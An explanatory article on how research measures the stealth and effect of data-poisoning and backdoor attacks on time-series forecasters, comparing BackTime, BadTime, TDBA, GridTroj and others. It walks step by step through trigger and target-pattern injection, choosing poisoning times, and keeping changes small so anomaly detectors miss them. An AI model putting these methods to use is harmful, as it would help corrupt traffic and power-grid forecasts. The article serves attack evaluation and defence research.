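# Data poisoning of time series: how evaluations measure an attack's stealth and its effect

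## How a training series is poisoned, and what the attacker wants

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model later does. In a time series, a sequence of measurements ordered by time, the alteration usually consists of many short stretches of false readings. Operators of roads and power grids use models trained on such series to make forecasts, and they often assemble the series from sensors and suppliers outside their control. An attacker has to change the data enough for the model to learn from the change, but not so much that someone inspecting the data removes it. Researchers therefore evaluate an attack by its effect and its stealth, each of which can refer to several different quantities.

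### Series, channels and windows

PEMS03, a dataset of Californian highway traffic counts used throughout this research, has 358 channels. A channel is one of several variables that a series records at once. In PEMS03, each channel holds the counts from one road sensor, taken every five minutes, which makes 288 time steps a day and 26,208 in all.

A forecaster takes recent history and estimates the steps that follow. To train one, practitioners cut the long series into windows. Each window is one training example, with a history part (say 12 steps) and a future part (the next 12). Each window starts one step after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 steps, and PEMS03 yields 26,185 windows in total. The examples need no manual labels, because the correct answer for each history is whatever the sensors recorded next.

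Cutting the series this way makes the future part of one window part of the history of later windows. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on this overlap. A single false reading is a forecast target in some training examples and an input in others. If the history has L steps and the forecast has H, altering k consecutive steps changes L + H + k − 1 windows.

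In classification, the model receives a whole recording, such as a heartbeat trace, and assigns it to one of a few classes. Each recording has a label, so an attacker can add a small pattern to some recordings and switch their labels. A forecasting series has no labels, so the attacker must write the false answer into the series itself, where an inspector might see it.

### Degradation, backdoors and attacks on live inputs

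NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can access. Availability poisoning worsens the model's performance on inputs in general, so the operator can usually notice it in the ordinary performance figures.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a short pattern the attacker chooses. On all other inputs the model forecasts about as well as an unpoisoned one, so a test on clean data does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to the training series and later to the live input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both.

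Evasion attacks alter only the live input of a model trained on clean data, so screening the training series cannot detect them. Researchers have used them to steer the direction, size or timing of a forecast. They also complicate the measurement of backdoors, since a clean model may react to an unusual input too. The organisers of the spacecraft telemetry competition described in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) checked for this by confirming that the poisoned model reacted to the trigger and that a clean model did not.

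What an attacker might gain depends on who acts on the forecast. The competition's organisers warn of a spacecraft that repeatedly enters safe mode. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes false forecasts of congestion around the evening rush hour, timed differently for the main highway, the side roads and the streets near metro stations, so that drivers crowd on to the wrong routes. Both examples are hypothetical scenarios, not reported incidents.

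### One poisoning event, step by step

Most later work borrows its setting from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, who introduced backdoors to the forecasting of many channels at once. Their attack, BackTime, targets models that read 12 steps and forecast 12. The trigger lasts 4 steps. The target pattern, meaning the future values that the attacker wants the model to forecast after a trigger, lasts 7. A poisoning event is one place in the training series where the attacker has written both. With invented numbers for one sensor, it goes like this:

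1. The attacker picks 30% of the channels, about 107 of the 358 in PEMS03.
2. The attacker picks 3% of the time steps. BackTime takes those where a model trained on clean data forecasts worst, because Lin and colleagues found that backdoors take hold more easily there.
3. Suppose the sensor counted 200 vehicles just before the event. The attacker overwrites the next four readings with 200 plus small offsets: 204, 197, 203, 196.
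4. The attacker overwrites the following seven readings with 200 plus the target pattern: 210, 220, 230, 240, 230, 220, 210. This shape is a cone; the paper also tests a rising trend and an up-and-down shape.
5. The victim receives the series, cuts it into windows and trains as usual.
6. After deployment, the attacker writes a trigger into the latest four readings of the live input. If the attack worked, the model forecasts the cone.

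The attacker must choose the live trigger before the readings it replaces arrive, so the choice can depend only on past data. In a variant by Liu and colleagues, the target pattern can start some time after the trigger ends, with a different delay on each channel. In another variant, the organisers of the spacecraft competition add the trigger to the readings instead of overwriting them. They plant it in identical pairs, so that the model learns to forecast a copy of the trigger.

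The 11 altered steps enter 12 + 12 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows, but only one of these has the complete trigger in its history and the complete target pattern in its future. In the next six windows, the history still holds the complete trigger, but part of the target pattern has moved into the history too. The other 27 either lack the complete trigger in their history or have none of the target pattern in their future. So "poisoned window" has no obvious definition. Lin and colleagues treat the backdoor as active only when the history holds the whole trigger, and weight the window by how much of the target pattern remains in its future. An evaluator who reports the share of poisoned windows that a detector found has to say which of the 34 count.

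The 3% is the temporal injection rate, which Obioma and colleagues explicitly define as the share of time steps at which events are placed. The share of steps the attacker alters can be larger, because each event lasts 11 steps. The training part of PEMS03 is 60% of the series, or roughly 15,700 steps, so a 3% rate gives about 470 events. These could cover up to a third of the time steps on the attacked channels, or less if events overlap.

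### Who runs the training

In the BackTime setting, the attacker only alters data. The victim chooses the model and trains it, and the attacker cannot intervene. Studies differ on how much this attacker knows. Liu and colleagues assume no knowledge of the victim's model, whereas Obioma and colleagues allow the attacker to practise on a model of the same family. The defender holds the poisoned series and can work on it at every stage. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training, or on live inputs. The defender usually lacks a clean copy for comparison. Some defences assume a small verified one, which is expensive to obtain.

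Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, instead assume that the victim uploads its data, model architecture and training configuration to an outside platform that the attacker runs. The attacker can poison the data and rewrite the training procedure, for example to give the few poisoned examples extra weight. The attacker can also poison a single window without changing its neighbours, so the poison does not spill into 34 windows. The only thing the attacker cannot change is the architecture, because the victim can inspect it.

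The victim cannot detect the poisoning by screening the training series, because its own copy is clean and the poisoned version never leaves the platform. It can instead examine the returned model, retrain it on some of the clean data, or monitor live inputs for triggers.

The two threat models also make stealth scores hard to compare. Xiang and colleagues run the same anomaly detectors on both attacks, but on different kinds of data. They test BackTime on a poisoned series, which contains triggers and target patterns, and BadTime on live inputs, which contain only triggers. Each choice fits its threat model, but the detectors have less to find in the BadTime data, which may explain some of BadTime's advantage in stealth.

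### The measures

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between a forecast and a reference, ignoring sign. Suppose that after the trigger above, a model forecasts 208, 217 and 229 vehicles for the next three steps. The attacker wanted 210, 220 and 230, and the road carried 198, 201 and 195. The forecast differs from the attacker's values by 2, 3 and 1, an MAE of 2, and from the true values by 10, 16 and 34, an MAE of 20.

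Evaluations of backdoors use MAE in two ways. Clean error is the MAE between the forecast on inputs without a trigger and what really happened. Target error is the MAE between the forecast on triggered inputs and the target pattern, so a low value means a strong attack; papers write it MAE_A, MAE_P or MAE_pa. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output, also depends on comparing the forecast with the target pattern. MAE is in the units of the data, so raw values can't be compared across datasets. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on clean data had an average clean error of 17.27 on PEMS03 and 1.25 on ETTm1, a dataset from electricity transformers, but this does not mean that the ETTm1 forecasts were better.

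The remaining measures concern detectors, programs that score how unusual each time step or window looks. For example, suppose a detector flags every window that scores above a threshold. Out of 1,000 windows, 50 of them poisoned, it might flag 40 of the poisoned windows and 95 of the 950 clean ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of poisoned windows that the detector flags | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
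| False positive rate | Share of clean windows that the detector flags | 95 / 950 = 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged windows that are poisoned | 40 / 135 = 0.30 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate | 0.43 |

F1 depends on the detector's threshold and on the share of windows that are poisoned. A detector that flags half of all windows at random would score about 0.09 in this example, but 0.5 if half of the windows were poisoned. Readers therefore need to know that share to interpret an F1 score.

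AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. It is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one. If two poisoned windows score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the poisoned window scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the poison tends to look more ordinary to the detector than the clean data.

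Because AUC averages over all thresholds, it can hide a detector that is useless on most of the poison but reliable on its few highest-scoring alarms, which are the ones a busy operator would check. Xiang and colleagues also report the true positive rate at a threshold that flags 5% of clean items, which helps reveal such a detector. Guessing would score 0.05 on this measure.

### Three properties that papers call stealth

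Liu and colleagues mean three things by stealth within one paper. When they limit the size of the trigger and the target pattern, stealth means that the altered series stays close to the original. When they run an anomaly detector and obtain AUCs near 0.5, it means that a particular detector misses the change. When they report low error on the parts of a forecast that the attacker did not target, it means that the model behaves normally. Other papers use only the clean error to show that the model behaves normally.

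None of the three guarantees another. A small change can stand out in a normally smooth channel, while a large one can go unnoticed in a channel full of jumps. The model's clean error doesn't show whether someone could have spotted the poison before training. On PEMS04, a sister dataset of PEMS03, Liu and colleagues report almost the same clean error for BackTime (22.28) and one version of their own attack (22.42), but BackTime is somewhat easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.575 compared with 0.495.

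Researchers can judge the stealth of an image attack by whether a viewer notices the odd patch in a photograph. Lin and colleagues argue that this fails for time series, because reading them takes specialist knowledge and people find modifications harder to see than in pictures or text. For example, the invented trigger above, a count that goes from 200 to 204, 197, 203 and 196, looks like ordinary traffic. The amount of data makes inspection harder still, as PEMS03 holds more than nine million readings. Lin and colleagues instead use anomaly detectors, reasoning that a conspicuous trigger would register as an anomaly. This test is repeatable, but a low score shows only that one program, trained and applied in one way, missed the poison.

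## Measuring whether the attack changes the model's output

Evaluators measure an attack on a classifier by counting how often the model gives the label the attacker wants. For example, an attacker may want a heartbeat classifier to label every recording that contains the trigger as normal. If an evaluator adds the trigger to 400 recordings of abnormal heartbeats and the model labels 380 of them normal, the attack success rate is 95%. The evaluator leaves out normal heartbeats because the model would probably label them normal anyway. Evaluators also report clean accuracy, the share of recordings without a trigger that the model labels correctly. If the poisoned model scores 97.0% and a model trained on clean data scores 97.3%, an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

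Accidental successes hardly matter here. If the model labels 12 of the same 400 recordings normal when they contain no trigger, accidents account for only about 3 of the 95 percentage points. Accidental successes matter much more in forecasting, where the output is a series of numbers. A forecast almost never equals the target pattern exactly, but it often comes fairly close without any attack, since attackers keep the target pattern near the recent readings. An evaluator has to measure both how close the forecast comes and how much of that closeness the attack caused.

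### What each error measure averages

A successful backdoor keeps both clean error and target error low, but papers compute target error over different parts of the forecast. Liu and colleagues count only the steps and channels where the target pattern should appear, while Xiang and colleagues count the whole forecast of the attacked channel. In Xiang and colleagues' standard setting, this forecast is 96 steps long, with the target pattern in the first 52 and the true readings in the other 44. Even a perfect backdoor would leave the ordinary forecasting error on those 44 steps, so the two papers' target errors are not comparable, even on the same dataset.

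Both groups also measure side effects. BadTime, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, writes its trigger into two channels to change the forecast of one. The false readings could also disturb the forecasts for other channels, which an operator might notice. Xiang and colleagues therefore measure the error on the channels the attacker did not target, comparing the forecast on triggered inputs with the actual values. Across 42 combinations of dataset and model, this error was on average 0.9% higher than that of clean models on clean inputs. Individual cases varied more, and for one model of currency exchange rates the error rose from 0.242 to 0.278, or 15%.

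Liu and colleagues' third measure instead covers everything outside the target pattern, including the remaining steps of the attacked channels. This suits their attack, TDBA, whose delayed target pattern can have ordinary steps before and after it.

### How much an unoptimised trigger achieves

BackTime uses a neural network to design its triggers. To test whether this helps, Lin and colleagues compared them with a trigger drawn at random within the same size limit and reused at every poisoning event. The table gives the target errors on PEMS03 for three forecasting models, with a cone as the target pattern.

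| Forecasting model | Clean training data, no trigger in the input | Random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
| Average | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |

On average, BackTime lowers the target error by 18.10, from 35.62 to 17.52. The random trigger lowers it by 13.63, or 75% as much. Some of the remaining difference may come from better timing rather than the optimised trigger, because BackTime poisons the moments that are hardest to forecast, whereas Lin and colleagues placed the random triggers at random times.

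The random trigger's share of the drop also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. On FEDformer, which Lin and colleagues used to design the BackTime triggers, the random trigger achieved 94% of the drop. On TimesNet it achieved none, and the same was true when the target pattern was a rising trend or an up-and-down shape. Optimising the trigger therefore mattered most on TimesNet, but it did not always help. On PEMS04 with FEDformer, the random trigger reached a lower target error (16.67) than BackTime (25.92), although BackTime did better on average across the three models.

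The first column of the table is a weak baseline because Lin and colleagues computed it on inputs without triggers. It shows how far an ordinary forecast lies from the target pattern. The BackTime column differs from it in both the training data and the live input, so if the trigger alone moves a clean model's forecast towards the target pattern, that shift is also counted as an effect of the poisoning. Separating the two effects requires the target error of a clean model on triggered inputs. Lin and colleagues measured this in an earlier experiment, when they were choosing which moments to poison, but not when they compared attacks. Xiang and colleagues also run their clean models only on clean inputs, and the results of Liu and colleagues include no clean model.

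Liu and colleagues improved the comparison in another respect by placing random triggers at the times that BackTime would choose. On PEMS03, averaged over the same three models, random triggers then reached a target error of 23.26 and BackTime 22.04, a much smaller gap than Lin and colleagues found. The two versions of TDBA reached 19.72 and 17.21. However, the test suited TDBA, because each channel's target pattern began after its own random delay and BackTime can only learn one delay at a time. Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime trigger generator for each delay and averaged the results, which probably understates how well BackTime performs in its intended setting.

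A simple baseline did well in this test too. It searches the training data for the stretch most similar to the target pattern and uses the readings just before that stretch as the trigger. On PEMS03 its target error was 18.61, lower than that of one version of TDBA. TDBA had a far clearer advantage on weather data, where its two versions had target errors of 3.48 and 3.68, compared with 7.39 for this baseline and 23.22 for BackTime.

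### BackTime on longer forecasts

All of these forecasts cover 12 steps. Xiang and colleagues re-ran BackTime on forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, with TimesNet on ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from electricity transformers. The target errors below are on a different scale from the traffic errors.

| Steps forecast | Clean model, no trigger | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
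| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

BackTime lowers the target error by 4% to 14%, so its trigger barely moves these forecasts. BadTime lowers it by 45% to 57%. But BackTime's result depends on the victim's model. When Xiang and colleagues tried six models on seven datasets at 96 steps, BackTime had almost no average effect on four of the models but lowered the target error by 23% on TSMixer and 19% on TimeMixer.

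Xiang and colleagues also adjusted two weights in BadTime's training for each combination of dataset and model while watching the loss curves and sample forecasts. An attacker who only alters data could not do this. Xiang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving BackTime the same target channel and target pattern as BadTime, but the gap between the two attacks still reflects control over training as well as the trigger's design.

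### When the target resembles the true future

Target error can be low even when no attack has taken place. Suppose the attacker's cone begins 210, 220, 230, and traffic is rising at the start of the morning rush, so the true counts are 212, 219 and 231 vehicles. A clean model that forecasts these counts perfectly has a target error of 1.3, while the successful attack in the earlier example had a target error of 2. Target error alone would suggest that the clean model is more thoroughly backdoored than the poisoned one.

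Lin and colleagues accounted for this problem when choosing moments to poison. They ran a clean model on the triggered data and subtracted its target error from the poisoned model's. If the target resembles the true future, both errors are low and the difference is near zero, so an accidental match is not counted as a success.

Obioma and colleagues instead compare each forecast with both possible answers. They take every pair of a triggered test window and an attacked channel, and look only at the steps that the target pattern covers. The attack succeeds on a pair if the forecast is nearer to the target pattern than to the true future:

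ASR = (number of pairs where MAE(forecast, target) < MAE(forecast, truth)) / (number of pairs)

Ties count as failures. In the earlier example, the forecast is on average 2 vehicles from the target and 20 from the truth, so it counts as a success. The perfect rush-hour forecast is 1.3 from the target and 0 from the truth, so it counts as a failure.

The attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't depend on the units of the data, but it doesn't measure how far the forecast moved. If the road would carry a steady 200 vehicles and the attacker wants 240, a forecast of 221 counts as a full success, although it falls 19 vehicles short. When the target and the truth are nearly equal, an error of a single vehicle can decide whether the attack counts as a success. Reporting target error alongside ASR shows how far the forecast is from the target, but it doesn't make ASR more reliable when the target is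 close to the truth.

To deal with accidental successes, Obioma and colleagues run the same poisoned model on the same windows without the trigger and count again. They call the difference the implanted effect:

Implanted effect = ASR with the trigger − ASR without the trigger

Each result is an average over six forecasting models trained on the poisoned dataset. On PEMS03, BackTime has an ASR of 0.787 with the trigger and 0.182 without it, so its implanted effect is the difference, 0.605. TDBA has an ASR of 0.614 with the trigger and 0.373 without it, so its implanted effect is 0.241, and more than half of its apparent successes would have happened without the trigger. TDBA is 40% as strong as BackTime by implanted effect, compared with 78% by ASR alone.

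The correction is larger still on electricity consumption data. TDBA's ASR is 0.363, but the same models reach 0.311 without any trigger, so the implanted effect is 0.052. The implanted effect for BackTime on the same data is 0.826.

These results reverse the ranking that Liu and colleagues reported. Obioma and colleagues also find a lower target error for BackTime than for TDBA on PEMS03 (17.5 against 21.4). The most likely reason is that they tested BackTime with its target pattern immediately after the trigger, as Lin and colleagues designed it, and TDBA with random delays. Neither ranking shows which attack is stronger in general, because the model's task differs in difficulty between the two attacks.

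### Models that have never seen the poison

Subtracting the success rate without the trigger removes accidental matches, but it doesn't show whether a clean model would also react to the trigger. For example, if the trigger bends the last few readings upwards, a clean model may well forecast a rise. If the target pattern also rises, the trigger then brings the forecast closer to the target without any backdoor.

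Obioma and colleagues checked for this by giving the same triggers to models they had trained on clean data. The table shows averages over five datasets and six forecasting models. The clean models' rates without a trigger can be calculated by subtraction from the figures in the paper.

| Attack and training data | ASR with the trigger | ASR without the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, poisoned | 0.795 | 0.151 | 0.644 |
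| BackTime, clean | 0.230 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| TDBA, poisoned | 0.540 | 0.355 | 0.185 |
| TDBA, clean | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.207 |

For BackTime, poisoning raises the difference from 0.115 to 0.644, so most of the effect comes from the training data. For TDBA, the trigger changes the output of clean models slightly more than that of poisoned ones (0.207 against 0.185). On this measure, an attacker would do just as well with an evasion attack, which alters only the live input.

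TDBA's poisoning raises the ASR by 0.051 with the trigger and by 0.073 without it. The models seem to have learned to forecast something like the target pattern more often with or without the trigger, which a backdoor is supposed to avoid. These figures are averages, so TDBA may still implant a real backdoor in some combinations of model and dataset. Reactions to triggers vary a lot between models. Obioma and colleagues found that iTransformer responds to BackTime's triggers even after clean training, while Informer barely responds after poisoning.

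The control matters most for weak attacks. Obioma and colleagues restricted BackTime to 10% of the channels and 1% of the time steps. On PEMS03, the poisoned model had an ASR of 0.244 on triggered inputs and a clean model had 0.183, so three quarters of the successes needed no poisoning. On the electricity data, with the same restrictions, the poisoned model had an ASR of 0.893 and the clean model 0.055, so poisoning accounted for nearly all the successes.

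Tests of a defence also need the clean-model control, because a clean model still reacts to some triggers. A defence that removes every trace of poison should leave a model that behaves like a clean one, so an evaluator who expects the implanted effect to fall to zero could mistake a perfect defence against TDBA for a failure.

In another experiment, Obioma and colleagues took a PEMS03 series poisoned by BackTime, removed the triggers and left the target patterns in place. A model trained on this series had never seen the triggers, but when it received them at test time, the implanted effect was 0.745, compared with 0.806 for the complete poison. When the researchers kept the triggers and removed the target patterns, the effect fell to 0.023. So a large implanted effect does not prove that the model learned to recognise the particular trigger in its training data. It may have learned to forecast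 the target pattern after many kinds of small disturbance.

### Clean error as a measure of stealth

Liu and colleagues treat low clean error and low error outside the target pattern as evidence that an attack is stealthy. Low clean error is necessary for a backdoor, since an operator would reject or retrain a model that forecasts badly. On PEMS03, the two versions of TDBA have clean errors of 17.51 and 18.32, against 17.53 for BackTime. Clean error can also show that an attack harms forecasts on clean data. On weather data with TimesNet, one version of TDBA has a clean error of 26.91, almost twice BackTime's 14.28.

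Comparing one attack with another doesn't show that either is inconspicuous, because both may have damaged the model. Obioma and colleagues found that models trained on clean electricity data had a mean clean error of 369, and that BackTime raised it to 611, an increase of 66%. An evaluator can see the damage by comparing the two figures. The victim has only the poisoned series and cannot train a clean model for comparison, so the victim might accept 611 as normal for the task. A large rise in clean error can therefore go unnoticed in practice, even though papers count it against an attack's stealth.

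Small differences are also hard to interpret because error can vary between training runs. In the results of Lin and colleagues, FEDformer has a clean error of 28.83 on PEMS04 after clean training and between 17.95 and 21.51 after the four kinds of poisoning. On weather data, the three models average 12.75 after clean training and 8.43 after BackTime. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a forecaster this much, so the training on clean data probably went badly, even though Lin and colleagues averaged three runs. With variation this large, BackTime's increase on PEMS03, from 17.27 to 18.23, could be due to the attack or to chance. Readers need the spread between training runs to tell which.

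A victim also cannot tell from clean error alone whether a defence has removed a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues applied three defences, which removed between about an eighth and nearly all of BadTime's backdoor. In every case, the clean error stayed within 0.05 of a clean model's.

### Poisoning that makes ordinary forecasts worse

In availability poisoning, the attacker wants to raise the model's clean error. The natural measure is the percentage by which the model's error on ordinary inputs exceeds that of a model trained without the attack. Target error and ASR do not apply, because there is no trigger or target pattern.

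*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) measures how an attack changes household energy forecasts. In federated learning, each building trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the average to every building. One building with false data can therefore make the other buildings' forecasts less accurate. The experiments used half-hourly readings from 20 Australian households. In each group of buildings, one trained on altered readings, and Sievers and colleagues measured the forecast error for the buildings with unaltered data.

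They compared random noise with changes from a neural network they trained to maximise forecasting errors. The table shows the increase in root mean squared error at the strongest setting they tried. This metric penalises large misses more heavily than MAE does.

| Quantity forecast | Random noise | Designed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 20% | 46% |
| Solar generation | 41% | 131% |
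| Demand minus solar generation | 27% | 27% |

The 131% is a worst case in several ways. Sievers and colleagues chose groups of only two buildings as a stress test, so the attacked building supplied half of the averaged model. The changes affected every time step of that building's training data and could reach 0.9 on normalised readings, while the clean error for solar generation was only about 0.07. An inspector with access to the building's data would probably notice changes of this size. The 131% also averages the results for two kinds of model, a 152% rise in error for the simpler one and a 109% rise for the other. Larger changes did not always do more harm. For demand minus solar generation, designed changes of up to 0.6 raised the error by 49%, more than changes of up to 0.9 did.

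Sievers and colleagues also tested what they call a backdoor, with the time of day as its trigger. The attacked building altered its readings only between 10:30 and 12:30, to spoil everyone's forecasts for those two hours. The attacker never has to alter the live input, because the trigger time comes every day. The attack has no target pattern, so the study again measures the rise in forecast error, this time within those two hours. At the strongest setting, the designed changes raised the error by 48% for solar generation, 26% for demand minus solar and 9% for demand. Random noise raised the error for demand more, by 14%.

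The error rose by 131% over the whole day and by 48% around midday, when solar panels produce most, but these percentages have different baselines. The clean error is 0.068 over the whole day and 0.117 around midday. The absolute increases, 0.089 and 0.056, are much closer together, so it would be wrong to conclude from the percentages that the backdoor is about a third as strong around midday.

### Damage to the decisions that follow

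Equally large forecast errors can have very different consequences when people act on the forecasts. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured those consequences for local power networks. Its attack, GridTroj, chooses its target pattern to disrupt the network's operation, while BackTime and BadTime use simple fixed shapes.

The evaluation follows the whole chain from forecast to result:

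1. A model forecasts solar generation and other local energy resources for the next day.
2. An optimisation program uses the forecast to plan the operation of the network, for example when to charge batteries.
3. Chen and colleagues apply this plan to what really happened.
4. They compare the result with the best plan that an operator could have made with perfect knowledge of the day.

The gap is the relative shortfall against that perfect plan. The study also reports how often voltages leave the permitted range, which is within 5% of the nominal value. The table shows the average gap over four standard test networks with 13 to 123 nodes.

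| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping voltages in range with little power loss | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| Minimising operating cost | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Both, with electric vehicles to charge | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 |

The clean model is an essential baseline because even its forecasts contain errors and lead to imperfect plans. In the third task, the gap rises from about 3% with a clean model to 28% under GridTroj, while voltage violations rise from 0.14% to 0.48%. Chen and colleagues also show that GridTroj can cause a larger loss than BackTime with a smaller deviation in the attacked part of the forecast, so ranking the two attacks only by how far they moved the forecast would put them in the wrong order.

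The study defines attack efficiency as the rise in the operator's objective, such as cost, divided by the size of the deviation. In the third task, GridTroj scores 1.65 and BackTime 0.95. The ratio is useful for comparing attacks on the same task, but it is a poor measure of total harm, since a tiny deviation that raises cost only slightly can still score highly.

Some of the measured gap may not come from the trigger, because poisoned models can forecast slightly worse even on clean inputs. On the 33-node network, the clean error is 0.163 for the clean model, 0.172 for GridTroj and 0.203 for BackTime. It is 0.271 for an older poisoning attack in the same comparison, partly because that attack uses linear regression, while the clean baseline is a modern neural network. Part of the older attack's gap therefore comes from its weaker forecaster. Running the optimisation on each poisoned model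 with and without the trigger would separate the trigger's effect from the model's lower accuracy on clean inputs, as the implanted effect does for forecasts.

The harm also depends on what the operator can do. In a case study on the 33-node network, the triggered model forecast too much solar power. The resulting plan left the batteries without enough charge, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back electric vehicle charging in the evening. The settings of the voltage equipment did not change. If the operator could limit vehicle charging at any moment, the false forecast only raised costs. If the operator could not, the optimisation program found no workable plan.

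## Measuring how much of the data was changed, and by how much

An evaluator can compare the poisoned series with the original to measure how many readings the attacker altered and by how much. This comparison can be made before any training, whereas target error and attack success rate require a trained model. It requires both versions of the series, which researchers testing an attack have but a defender usually doesn't.

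### The largest change and the average change

Let x_t be the original reading at step t and x′_t the poisoned one, so the change at that step is x′_t − x_t. The L-infinity norm (L∞) of these changes is the size of the largest one. Their root mean square (RMS) is an average size over all n readings that gives large changes extra weight.

L∞ = max |x′_t − x_t|

RMS = √( (1/n) Σ (x′_t − x_t)² )

If an attacker changes four readings by 4, −3, 3 and −4 vehicles, the largest change is 4 and the RMS is 3.5. If the attacker changes only the first of the four, the largest change is still 4, but the RMS falls to 2. The RMS also depends on how many unaltered readings the evaluator includes in the average.

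BackTime limits the largest change, with separate limits for the trigger and the target pattern. They need different limits because a trigger can be faint, but the target pattern has to be as large as the false forecast the attacker wants.

*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), an early study of attacks on classifiers, measured both the share of recordings changed and the size of the changes. Its attack, TSBA, uses a neural network to design a different trigger for each recording and adds the trigger along the recording's whole length. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the recordings and clipped every change to 10% of the recording's amplitude, the difference between its highest and lowest readings. The finished triggers were much smaller, with an average RMS of 2.1% of the amplitude across 13 datasets.

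Jiang and colleagues compared TSBA with two simpler kinds of trigger. One was a repeated imitation of power-line noise at 10% of the amplitude. The other replaced 5% of the readings with the series' highest and lowest values in turn, so a single change could be almost as large as the whole amplitude. These larger changes were less effective on a dataset called BirdChicken. With the same type of classifier, they had a success rate of 52% when placed at the start of the recording, compared with 79% for the noise.

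RMS alone might not distinguish these two triggers. If each jump covered half the amplitude, the RMS over the whole recording would be √(0.05 × 0.5²), or about 11%, close to the noise's 10%, even though the largest change would be five times as big.

Jiang and colleagues also switched the labels of the poisoned recordings, which the 2.1% leaves out because it measures only changes to the readings. They measured the triggers' size with one classifier architecture and the main success rates with three others, so the two results come from different models.

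### Limits on the pattern and changes to the data

BackTime limits offsets from the reading just before the trigger. A limit on the target pattern therefore restricts how far the false readings can be from that earlier reading, but not how far they can be from the readings they replace.

In the earlier invented example, the cone rises 40 vehicles above a starting count of 200. If the road would have carried a steady 200, the largest change is 40. But suppose the attacker places the same cone at the start of the morning rush:

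| | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 215 | 228 | 240 | 255 | 268 | 280 | 290 |
| False count | 210 | 220 | 230 | 240 | 230 | 220 | 210 |
| Change | −5 | −8 | −10 | −15 | −38 | −60 | −80 |

The largest change is now 80, twice the height of the cone. Obioma and colleagues use this second definition, measuring the attacker's deviation from the values that would otherwise have been recorded. The two definitions may differ widely in practice, because BackTime poisons the moments that are hardest to forecast, which likely include times when the series is changing quickly.

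### Smoothness, range and frequency

Two changes of equal size can have very different shapes, so Xiang and colleagues train BadTime's trigger with a penalty for abrupt steps. They take the difference between each value in the trigger and the one before it, subtract a threshold of 0.8, and square whatever remains above zero. A step of 0.7 adds no penalty, while a step of 1.0 adds 0.04.

This penalty does not fully cover the points where the trigger meets the real data. Xiang and colleagues compare the trigger's first value with the preceding reading averaged over a batch of training examples, so the jump in a single example can be larger than the one the penalty measures. The formula also has no term for the jump from the trigger's last value back to the next real reading. An evaluator can check the jumps at both ends of every trigger directly.

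A second penalty applies when the trigger goes below the channel's lowest historical reading or above its highest. By default, the smoothness penalty has a weight of 0.01 and the range penalty a weight of 2, while the term for reaching the target pattern has a weight of 15. Neither penalty is a firm limit, so the finished trigger could still make abrupt steps or leave the historical range if that strengthened the attack. An evaluator therefore has to measure the trigger after training.

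Codes for missing values can make a channel's range misleading. Obioma and colleagues found such codes in the weather dataset. If a wind channel normally reads between 0 and 20 but contains the code −9999, 10% of its amplitude is about 1,000, and a limit based on amplitude would allow almost any change. They instead use the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, and exclude a channel from any training window in which it has a value beyond three times that range. This removed 0.065% of the window-channel pairs in the weather data and none in the other four datasets.

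Even without such codes, a value can lie within the historical range and still be implausible, such as a rush-hour traffic count at three in the morning.

Evaluators can also compare frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves, from slow daily cycles to rapid jitter, and gives the strength of each. Jiang and colleagues plotted these strengths for two recordings before and after poisoning, and judged by eye that the plots were almost the same. A numerical measure of similarity would have made it easier to compare attacks, but they did not calculate one.

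A measure of how much poisoning changes the spectrum has to keep the frequencies separate to show where the change is concentrated. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared changes is the same in the readings and in their Fourier transform, apart from a constant factor, so adding up the squared changes over all frequencies gives the same information as the RMS. A repeated hum strengthens a few frequencies and may appear as a clear peak. A single short pulse is spread thinly over many frequencies, so it can be almost invisible in the spectrum of a long recording. For a trigger that lasts only a few time steps, it makes more sense to compare short stretches around each occurrence.

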